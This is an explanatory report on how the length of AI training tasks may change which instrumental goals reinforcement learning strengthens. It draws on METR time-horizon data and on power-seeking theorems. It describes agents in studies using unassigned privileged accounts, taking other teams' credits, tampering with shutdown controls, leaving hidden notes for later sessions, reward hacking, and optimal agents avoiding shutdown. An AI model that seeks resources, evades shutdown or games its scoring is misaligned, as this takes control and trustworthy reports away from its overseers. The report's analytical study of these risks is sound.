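# How longer tasks change which instrumental goals AI training reinforces

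## What instrumental goals are and how training strengthens them

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps achieve other things. An intrinsic goal, which philosophers also call a final or terminal goal, is something the agent pursues for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the difference with a person called Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy eating vegetables, which makes it an end in itself, or she may dislike the taste and eat them for her health, in which case she would switch to ice cream if it were healthy. An observer can't tell from her choice alone whether eating vegetables is an intrinsic or an instrumental goal.

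The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because developers train AI agents, programs that carry out a task through many actions, largely by rewarding results. Training can therefore strengthen whatever helps produce those results, such as looking things up, building tools, gathering computing power and staying switched on. Some of these behaviors are useful, but others worry people who work on AI safety, since an agent that hoards access rights or resists interruption is harder to control. The balance between useful and worrying behaviors probably depends on how long the tasks are, and agents that once trained on tasks of a few minutes are moving to tasks of days and weeks.

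The word "goal" is imprecise when applied to a machine. In this report, it describes what an agent reliably does and leaves open what goes on inside the agent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise points out that goals can be unstated, in which case observers infer them from behaviour.

### Two lists of things that help with almost anything

The idea that very different agents would pursue the same means goes back to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). Omohundro argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to model and improve themselves, make their goals explicit, protect those goals from modification, keep themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He calls these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) applies the argument to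 a robot whose one goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess while switched off, so it will act to stay on. More energy and matter would let it play more chess, so it will acquire those too.

Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that achieving certain instrumental goals raises the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's five categories are self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's current final goals unchanged), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition.

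The "therefore" in that thesis can be disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help most people get most of what they want, but most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too.

Both lists were written with very capable, hypothetical machines in mind. For present-day agents, the conditions Bostrom attaches are more useful than the categories. The argument for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends some way into the future. The value of a piece of information is how much it improves the expected result of the agent's best decision, so information that will never change a decision has no value. Gathering resources may often not be worth the effort for agents that lack easy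 ways to acquire them or to turn them into something useful. All of these conditions involve a tradeoff between what an agent gives up now and what it can use later, and the time left in the task limits how much later use there can be.

### Five goals in a coding agent's work

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits a software project. Suppose one is first given a bug that takes about ten minutes to fix, and then a month-long project to move a company's billing system to a new database. Task length here means working time, which is one of several possible measures. Five instrumental goals can arise in work like this.

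| Goal | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Finding out what the task requires | Reading the error log and the failing test before changing any code |
| Tool competence | Skill in using and building the instruments a task needs, such as scripts, search and tests | Writing a script that reproduces the bug with one command |
| Resource accumulation | Gathering money, computing power, access rights or other means beyond what the next step needs | Requesting a larger computing quota than the current job uses |
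| Option preservation | Keeping later choices open at some present cost | Running the old database alongside the new one so that the project can turn back |
| Continuity | The agent's continued operation, with its work and objectives intact, until the task is done | Saving notes and checkpoints so that a restart does not lose a week's work |

Information and tool competence correspond roughly to Bostrom's cognitive enhancement and technological perfection, and continuity combines self-preservation with goal-content integrity. Option preservation is not a separate item on either list. It became prominent through later mathematical work, which Thorstad summarises as an attempt to prove that "most" reward functions in some sense favour keeping options open.

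All the examples in the table are things a conscientious engineer might do, but several have forbidden versions. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests agents on such cases. The agents could submit a job under a privileged account that nobody had assigned to them, take cloud credits from another team without finance approval, tamper with the controls that would shut down a machine, or leave hidden notes for their own future sessions. If the forbidden version works as well as the permitted one and the scoring doesn't penalise it, a reward for finishing the task will strengthen whichever one the agent uses.

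### How training strengthens an action

The relevant stage of training is reinforcement learning, which starts from a model that has already learned from a large amount of text. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes it as a loop in which the agent attempts a task, and the training process scores the attempt and then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

An agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to every action it could take in each situation. In a language model, the network's weights determine the policy. The reward is the number that scores what happened. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the start to the final reward. In the running example in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a coding agent's reward for an episode is the number of test cases its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a separate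 network that grades the work.

As an invented example, suppose the agent attempts the ten-minute bug eight times. In four attempts it runs the failing test before editing anything, and three of them succeed. In the other four it edits straight away, and one succeeds. A success earns 1 and a failure 0, so the average reward is 0.5. One common training method subtracts this average from each attempt's reward and shifts the probability of every action in that attempt in proportion to the difference. These differences add up to 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = +1 for the attempts that ran the test first and 1 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = −1 for those that edited straight away. On the next round the agent runs the test first more often because attempts that included this step succeeded more often, even though the step itself earned no reward.

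The adjustment also affects actions that made no difference. If the agent renamed a variable in some of the successful attempts, renaming becomes more likely too. Over many episodes, these increases and the matching decreases roughly cancel, because such actions appear about as often in failures as in successes. But training discourages an action that takes time and doesn't help. Suppose the agent spends two of its ten minutes requesting a computing quota that the fix never uses. Some of those attempts run out of time, which lowers their average reward and weakens the habit of asking. On the billing project, though, the same request might save three days in the final week.

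Where rewards arrive at several points in an episode, what counts for an action is the sum of the discounted rewards that follow it, which Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives under its technical name, the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now.

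### A behaviour, a habit and a goal that outlasts its use

The fact that an agent gathered resources is not enough to conclude that it wants resources.

A behaviour is an action that helps in one task, such as asking for more disk space when a build has run out. A habit is a disposition that training has strengthened across many tasks, such as asking for extra disk space at the start of most jobs. An intrinsic goal becomes visible when the action is no longer useful. For example, the agent keeps collecting disk space on jobs that need none, even when this makes it do those jobs worse.

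*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* measures the influence of a pattern inside the network by how much it changes the probabilities of actions, and across how many contexts. A pattern that applies widely plays a part in more episodes, so training adjusts it more overall than one that fits a single situation. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) apply this kind of reasoning to resources, arguing that many real-world tasks require acquiring them, so training could consistently reinforce doing so. This is a conjecture about the mixture of training tasks, and it holds only to the extent that those tasks reward acquiring resources.

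It is much less clear whether a habit then becomes an intrinsic goal. Ngo and colleagues describe the best-known demonstration, a small game from work by Langosco and colleagues. An agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest took one key. During training there were more chests than keys, so collecting every key was an excellent strategy. In the test there were more keys than chests, but the agent kept competently collecting keys, even though most were now useless. Kokotajlo describes a similar result with a small network that learned to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always somewhere near the top right corner. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the network went past it to the corner. In both cases, the intended goal and the learned one earned the same reward during training, so training could not have favored the intended one.

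Thorstad doubts that this carries over to language models. A simple game-playing agent may well hoard keys, but a system that has learned from text on nearly every subject can explain why hoarding them would be a mistake, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did so when Thorstad asked. Ngo and colleagues counter that a model can understand what its designers want without adopting it, since training selects goals by the reward they bring. Their argument seems stronger here, because a question tests what a model knows, while reinforcement learning strengthens what it does. They partly agree with Thorstad about breadth, accepting that a wider range of training tasks would remove many accidental correlations like the one between keys and chests. But they expect resource acquisition to remain because it helps with nearly every task. Kokotajlo and two fellow forecasters gave guesses of 50%, 80% and 50% for the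 chance that convergent goals or other stand-ins for reward would feature prominently in an advanced agent.

A means can also become an end when the reward function rewards it directly. Marklund and colleagues prove this for a small model with no final step. The agent waits in a common state until it gets a chance to move on, passes through an instrumental state where it loses 1 point, reaches a terminal state worth a large prize, and returns to the start. Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is 20 points and the chance of moving on is 1 in 100 at each step. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 a step. Now suppose the designers replace the 1-point loss with a 1-point reward because the instrumental state lies on the way to the prize. Completing cycles now earns 21/102, or about 0.21 points a step, while staying in the instrumental state earns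 1 point a step. The agent therefore stays there, and by the designers' true measure it loses a point at every step, the worst result the model allows. A developer who rewards a coding agent for each test it writes, on a project with no end date, runs a similar risk.

Watching an agent work doesn't show which of these has happened. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that the same behavior in training can come from different motivations and lead to radically different behavior in deployment. Comparing conditions, as *Instrumental Choices* does, is more informative. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues recorded the kind of shortcut they were looking for in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and they state that this label doesn't imply a particular cause. But they also compared two conditions that both permitted the shortcut, which was useful in only one of them. Where it was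 useless, the rate was close to zero, 7.6 percentage points lower than where it was useful. An agent that valued cloud credits for themselves would presumably have taken them anyway. The difference suggests that the behavior depends on usefulness, and it doesn't support an intrinsic goal.

### The claim and the judgement

The hypothesis is that short tasks mainly reward gathering information and using tools well, while long or open-ended tasks increasingly reward acquiring resources, keeping options open and staying in operation. A task is open-ended if achieving more always earns more reward.

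The claim is intuitively appealing in the case of the coding agent. In the ten-minute fix, reading the error log helps within a minute or two. Securing spare quota, setting up a fallback database and writing careful notes for a successor all take time, and the task ends before any of them is needed. During a month-long task, however, the quota may run out, the client may change the requirements, and somebody will very likely restart the machine. Ngo and colleagues make the same point about Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", noting that survival helps such an agent only until it has fetched the coffee.

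If the claim is right, it is only about which goals become relatively more important as tasks lengthen, since each goal can matter in both short and long tasks. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. It could still gather resources without limit, to count and recount the clips, as long as gathering them had no relevant downside. Similarly, a ten-minute task could reward taking a bigger quota if a single command would get it with no downside. Continuity can also matter in a short task, because the shutdown may happen during it, as it does in some of the brief scenarios in *Instrumental Choices*. And information is still useful in a month-long project.

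The reader has to judge which of the five goals a particular training run strengthens, given its tasks, their length and its scoring, and how their ranking would change if month-long projects replaced ten-minute fixes. No published procedure covers the whole of that judgement, so parts of it rest on calculation from stated assumptions. The answer describes the agent's habits. Claiming that an agent has come to value resources or its own continuation for their own sake requires a test like the one with the surplus keys, where the means is no longer useful and the agent has to choose.

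## Finding out how long the trained tasks are

When a developer says an agent was trained on month-long tasks, they could mean that the tasks would take a person a month, that the agent ran for a month, or that the final reward came a month after the first action. These lengths can differ by a factor of a hundred. What training reinforces depends on the delay between an action and the rewards that follow it, and outsiders know less about that delay than about most other parts of the process.

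### Six lengths that go by the name of horizon

The word "horizon" can refer to any of the following:

- Human working time is how long a person with the right skills would take to do the task.
- Running time is how long the agent takes by the clock.
- The number of actions counts the agent's steps, such as commands, searches and file edits.
- Episode length is the distance from the start of one attempt in training to its final reward.
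- The reward horizon is the stretch of later events whose results can strengthen or weaken an earlier action in training.
- Length of use is how long people keep the agent working after its release.

The reward horizon affects which behaviors training reinforces. For example, training can make an agent more likely to save checkpoints if a saved checkpoint helps it within that horizon. Saving a checkpoint that helps only later affects the reward only through the time it takes.

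The end of the episode and the discount factor, γ, both limit the reward horizon. A reward that arrives k steps later has weight γᵏ in the return. Over infinitely many steps, these weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which serves as the effective length of the discount. That length is 100 steps when γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps when γ = 0.999. The cutoff is gradual, so with γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one, a reward 100 steps away counts 37%, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts about 0.004%.

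When γ = 1, as in the eight attempts at the ten-minute bug, there is no discounting, so only the end of the episode limits the reward horizon.

A discount factor also means little unless we know what counts as a step. 100 steps might cover an hour of work if each step is a command, but they cover only a few sentences if each step is a token, the word or part of a word that a language model writes at a time.

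### How the other five mislead

Human working time is the measure of task length most easily mistaken for a delay, because it is given in hours. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, warns against this reading on its reference page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its time horizons measure how difficult tasks are, and agents typically finish several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. A task that takes a person eight hours might therefore be an episode of an hour or two for an agent.

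Running time can also overstate the delay. An agent that starts an overnight build and reads the result in the morning has run for ten hours but taken only two actions, so if rewards are discounted per action, the morning is one step away. Totals over many agents are an even worse measure of delay. OpenAI's research organization ran 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, and Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, pointed out that this measures running time, not discoveries or productivity. It doesn't measure task length either, since thirty separate 50-minute sessions would give the same total as one agent working for 25 hours without a break.

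The number of actions is a better measure of task length, but 4,000 actions could be one episode or a hundred episodes of forty. Episode length distinguishes these cases, but it still overstates the reward horizon when rewards are steeply discounted. For example, in an episode of 2,000 actions with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the final reward has practically no effect on the first action.

The length of time an agent is in use is also a misleading guide to the length of its training tasks. A company may run an agent for a year, but that year strengthens or weakens the model's habits only if the developer keeps training the model on what happens. A long period of use gives existing habits more time to affect what the agent does, but it is not evidence that training rewarded planning a year ahead.

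### How METR measures a task

Human working time has by far the best public record of the six, mostly because of METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take for tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's shorter account under the same title (2025), the unit was chosen because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step, and because the time experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

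To measure how long tasks are, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

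Each agent then makes six independent runs at every task, within a limit on time and on the amount of text it can produce, and a program scores the results. Staff check for runs that exploited the scoring. Finally METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the original form of the curve:

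ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human working time, α reflects how capable the agent is, and β sets how much its success falls each time the task doubles in length. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, and the t that solves the equation is the 50% time horizon. At p = 0.8 the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39. If β is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is five hours, the 80% horizon is 1.39/0.6, or about 2.3, doublings shorter. That is about a fifth as long, or one hour. An agent's time horizon therefore depends on how reliable its user needs it to be.

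The 50% figure also doesn't show how uneven an agent's results are. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that, among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This unevenness matters when inferring the length of training tasks from a time horizon. A horizon is a result of training, not a setting. An agent that has practiced only two-hour tasks may manage some twelve-hour ones, and a developer can include tasks that the agent nearly always fails. But under the method in the eight-attempt example, a task teaches the agent something only when some attempts succeed and others fail. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the agent learns nothing. At a success rate of 1%, this happens about 92% of the time. So developers have a reason to train on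 tasks not far beyond what the agent can already do. A growing horizon therefore probably goes along with longer training tasks, but it doesn't show precisely how long they are.

### From an hour to a working week

In the March 2025 work, the time horizon of the best models doubled steadily, about every seven months from 2019 on. In January 2026 METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Measured from 2023 on, the doubling time fell from 165 days with the old tasks (interval 129 to 211) to 131 days with the new ones (107 to 161). Measured from 2024 on, it was 89 days.

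The new tasks account for part of that change. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the line from GPT-4 to GPT-5 became steeper even though the models were the same.

The next table lists some 50% time horizons. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, a forecaster at METR. The others come from Time Horizon 1.1.

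| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen toward the bottom because the suite had too few hard tasks left. Cotra counts 19 software tasks in it that are estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter of 2025–26, already describes the suite as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

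On 20 November 2026, METR replaced the chart with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, and others that are more open-ended. Citing the update, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, on the technology news site The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which falls between the two recent doubling times in Time Horizon 1.1. Because the tasks have changed again, the difference is not evidence of a slowdown or a speedup.

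For the update, METR also tested models on work that a program can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes one test in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. It adds that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is vague or takes long to confirm. So a month-long project with a complete set of automatic tests is much easier to use as a training task than a month spent choosing a research direction.

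### How firm the human times are

The lengths of the longest tasks are the weakest part of the measurement. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks in the whole suite have a value supplied by an expert in place of a valid measurement.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They dropped the assumption that difficulty rises by the same amount with every doubling of human time and estimated the relationship from the data. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted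 success on held-out tasks better than METR's did on all 12 measures they tried. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but see no reason why tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours should follow the same line.

They also found that an agent's repeated runs at a task agreed far more often than independent runs would. All the runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that METR's approach implied. This is another sign that the time a task takes humans is only a rough guide to whether an agent can learn from it. If training tasks behave like these, an agent's runs at many tasks of a suitable length would still all succeed or all fail.

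On 29 November a blogger tested how much the uncertainty in the human times matters. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable:

- Including the uncertainty in the human times widened their intervals by 14%.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%.
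- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

That last factor would turn a horizon of 12 hours into one between 5 and 28 hours. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, but this hasn't been tested. If it did, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the times for easy tasks, and correcting for this could change the doubling time as well. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

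METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert who does such work every day, because its contractors know nothing about a project beforehand. METR also says its tasks are less messy than most jobs. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of using a scoring program.

Some of the long-task successes also come from reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the work. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score. Because there are so few long tasks, each decision can noticeably change the results. If reviewers threw out all the successes on 3 of the 14 long tasks that Opus 4.6 solved at least once, the share of long tasks it solved would drop from 74% to 58%.

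In training, an undetected shortcut inflates the score and also changes what the agent learns. Suppose a task would take a person eight hours, but the agent finds a way to make the tests pass in five minutes and gets its reward then. Training strengthens the shortcut. The eight-hour label is almost useless as a description of the task the agent learned, which would not have involved long-range habits such as keeping notes or securing spare capacity.

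### What companies report about delegated work

In 2026 some AI companies began to publish how well their agents do the work that employees give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

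OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a human two to four hours without help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) shows how much this varied by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. This is compatible with the September statement, since an agent can finish some tasks that take several days and still fail at about half of those that take an afternoon. But a reader who knew only the September statement would greatly overestimate how well agents do on a typical task.

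The technology writer Ramez Naam uses these data to make a broader argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Naam compares the horizons that OpenAI and Google see in their own work with the horizons that benchmarks would predict for the same models. At 80% success, the predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. For the best models as of 1 September, the predicted horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. That puts the real horizons at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Naam adds that the gap is widening, and attributes it to the fact that benchmarks can only include work whose success can be tested mechanically.

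Naam lists three objections from readers. One concerns the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Naam's predictions convert a model's score on this index into a METR horizon, so an error in the conversion would directly affect the ratios. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because Anthropic has released nothing as detailed, so this objection remains unanswered.

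The third objection, that some of the delegated tasks are impossible, is strong at 80% success. If no one can do 15% of what employees ask for, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall, but at only 59% of them to reach 50%. If more than 20% is impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon. A moderate share of impossible tasks could shrink the 80% horizon to minutes for an agent that does well on everything else.

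Impossible tasks would also explain why success at OpenAI seems to fall so slowly with length. It drops only from 80% at 12 minutes to 46% at about three hours, if the two figures describe similar agents. Something other than length must cause many of the failures, and the large differences between kinds of work also suggest this. Naam's data still show that METR's horizons are a poor guide to how long an agent can work reliably in an office. Newsroom America notes that OpenAI reports weaker results on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, and that people disagree about how to interpret the gap.

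METR's tasks may still be the better comparison for judging a training run. They are self-contained and a program scores them, and both properties make a task convenient for reinforcement learning. The delegated tasks are better evidence of the conditions an agent meets after training, when its habits have already formed.

### What labs disclose, and a conversion

Published figures now cover human working time, running time and success rates. But there seems to be no public account of how long training episodes are for the leading companies' current agents, how their lengths vary, or what discount factor applies. Remarks by individual researchers, such as one by Google DeepMind's Rohin Shah on the length of episodes, don't establish the settings of a particular run. Even invited outsiders can't always pass on what they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic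 in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The same concern would presumably apply to details of how a company trains its agents.

In the meantime, a reader can convert a project's length using assumed numbers and see which assumptions matter. The table does this for the month-long billing project. All its numbers are invented, though an agent working five times as fast as a person fits METR's "several times".

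| Quantity | Value | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Human working time | 160 hours | One engineer works four weeks of 40 hours |
| Running time | 32 hours | The agent works five times as fast |
| Number of actions | 3,840 | The agent takes one action every 30 seconds |
| Episode length | 192 actions, or 1.6 hours of running time | The developer splits the project into 20 equal pieces and scores each one separately |
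| Reward horizon | About 100 actions, or 50 minutes of running time | The discount factor is 0.99 per action |
| Length of use | 12 months | The company keeps the agent on to maintain the system |

The reward horizon covers work that would take a human about four hours, although the project takes a month and the agent stays in use for a year.

The split into 20 pieces makes a large difference, and it is a realistic assumption. Cotra argues that longer human work is easier to divide, and suspects that most very large software projects are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. Teams of agents could divide such projects further, using good records in place of one agent's memory. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole. Similarly, METR's definition of a task treats a thousand one-hour math problems in a row as a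 one-hour task done a thousand times.

The first-day request for a larger computing quota saves three days of work in the final week. If each piece of the project is its own episode, the saving falls in a different episode from the request. The request then affects the first piece's score only through the minutes the agent spent asking, so training slightly discourages it. If the whole project is one episode, the saving comes about 2,880 actions after the request. With a discount factor of 0.99, the saving counts for less than a trillionth of its value. With 0.9999 it counts for 75%, and without discounting it counts in full.

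## What the power-seeking theorems say about longer horizons

If training gives a late reward its full weight, an action on the first day can earn credit for what it makes possible in the last week. Which actions benefit depends on what the task rewards, and this varies between tasks. The power-seeking theorems allow for this by leaving the reward open. For an agent in a given situation, they compare how many rewards would make each first move the best one. These theorems are the nearest thing to a proof of instrumental convergence, and the best-known ones include the discount factor, so they bear directly on what a longer horizon changes.

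### Markov decision processes and POWER

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard mathematical model of acting step by step. It consists of a set of states, such as the squares of a board, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A reward function R assigns every state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and V*(s, γ) is that return when the agent starts in state s with discount factor γ.

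Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, keep the states and actions fixed and let the reward function vary. They take power to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it by how well an optimal agent would do on average:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't control that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, which keeps it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

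A longer horizon can make an option add less to a state's POWER if the option doesn't last. Turner and colleagues give small cases in which every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state that can only repeat itself has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Neither figure depends on γ. In a third case, the agent can stay where it is or step to a neighboring state that sends it straight back. POWER there is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 0.67 when γ is near 0 to 0.58 when γ is near 1. It falls because the agent can be in the neighboring state only every other step, and this limit matters more as later steps count for more.

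### How the theorems count reward functions

Turner and colleagues define what "most" reward functions favor by taking a reward function and reassigning its rewards to the states in every possible way. An inequality holds for most reward functions, written ≥most, if, for every starting function, at least as many of these reassignments strictly satisfy the inequality as strictly reverse it. The same definition works for probability distributions over reward functions.

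They describe an agent's options by its visit patterns. Each policy produces one pattern, which records how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. The patterns available from state s contain a copy of those available from state s′ if swapping the labels of some states turns every pattern from s′ into one from s. In that case,

POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1.

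There is a matching result for actions. Suppose the patterns that follow action a contain a copy of those that follow action a′, and the agent can reach the states beyond them only by taking one of these two actions now. Then

P(a is optimal) ≥most P(a′ is optimal) for every γ from 0 to 1.

If action a′ also doesn't lead back to the starting state, action a tends to seek more POWER, meaning that it leads on average to states with more POWER. The horizon doesn't change the direction of either result. But the conditions are demanding, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, because the two sets of patterns must match along the whole route, not only at the end.

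The results for γ = 1 need less. There the agent maximizes its average reward over an endless future, so anything it passes through on the way stops counting and only the long-run patterns matter. If the long-run patterns available from s contain a copy of those from s′, then s tends to have at least as much POWER. And if one set of long-run patterns, D, contains a copy of another, D′, and neither shares states with the remaining patterns that could be best, then

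P(an optimal agent ends up in D) ≥most P(an optimal agent ends up in D′).

An optimal agent tends not to end up in any one repeating state when it could reach others. Researchers usually model shutdown as a state the agent can't leave, so for most reward functions an optimal agent does better by avoiding it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. Moving into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while the other moves keep thousands of long-run patterns within reach. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, even though hardly any resemble the game's score.

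POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. How close γ must be varies from case to case.

### The hub example

A small example shows what happens at intermediate task lengths. An agent has two first moves. One leads to a state L, where it stays for the rest of the task. The other leads to a hub H, from which it can move to any of three states, A, B or C, and then stay there. All rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The task has T rewarded steps after the start, without discounting.

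Going to L earns T × R(L). Going to the hub earns R(H) once and then the best of the three rewards, M, for the remaining T − 1 steps. The hub is therefore better when

R(L) < [R(H) + (T − 1)M]/T.

The right-hand side is always between 0 and 1. Because R(L) is uniform, its chance of falling below any number x in that range is x, so the share of reward functions that favor the hub is simply the average of the right-hand side. R(H) averages 1/2, and the largest of three uniform numbers averages 3/4, which gives

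share = [1/2 + (T − 1) × 3/4]/T = 0.75 − 0.25/T.

With n states beyond the hub, the 3/4 becomes n/(n + 1).

| Rewarded steps | Share favoring a hub with 3 options | Share favoring a hub with 9 options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 70% |
| 5 | 70% | 82% |
| 10 | 72.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 74.75% | 89.6% |
| No limit | 75% | 90% |

The second step produces half of the total effect of length, and steps after about the tenth add little. The number of options limits how large the share can get. With only one state beyond the hub, the share is 50% at every length.

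Discounting gives the same result. In an endless task with discount factor γ, the share for the three-option hub is 0.5 + 0.25γ. This equals the share for a task of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is the effective length of the discount, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to the row for 100 steps.

The result for γ = 1 covers this example, but the results that hold for every γ don't, because the agent passes through H on the way to A and reaches L directly. The MDP has six states, so a reward function with six different values has 720 shuffles. L gets the highest of the four long-run rewards in 180 of them, and the other 540, or 75%, favor the hub.

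The effect levels off sooner when the agent reaches the choice sooner. If the agent has to pass through d states before it can choose among A, B and C, the share is 0.75 − 0.25d/T for a task of T steps, where T is at least d. With d = 100, the share is 50% for a task of 100 steps and reaches 72.5% only at 1,000 steps. If a fallback database takes a week to set up, a month-long project is not long by this measure, because the setup takes up about a quarter of it.

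The share also doesn't measure how much more reward the hub earns. Averaged over all reward functions, the hub earns (T − 1)/4 more points than L. This advantage is 0.25 points for two steps and 2.25 for ten, and it grows linearly with the number of steps. Its size would matter if reaching the hub meant giving up some reward.

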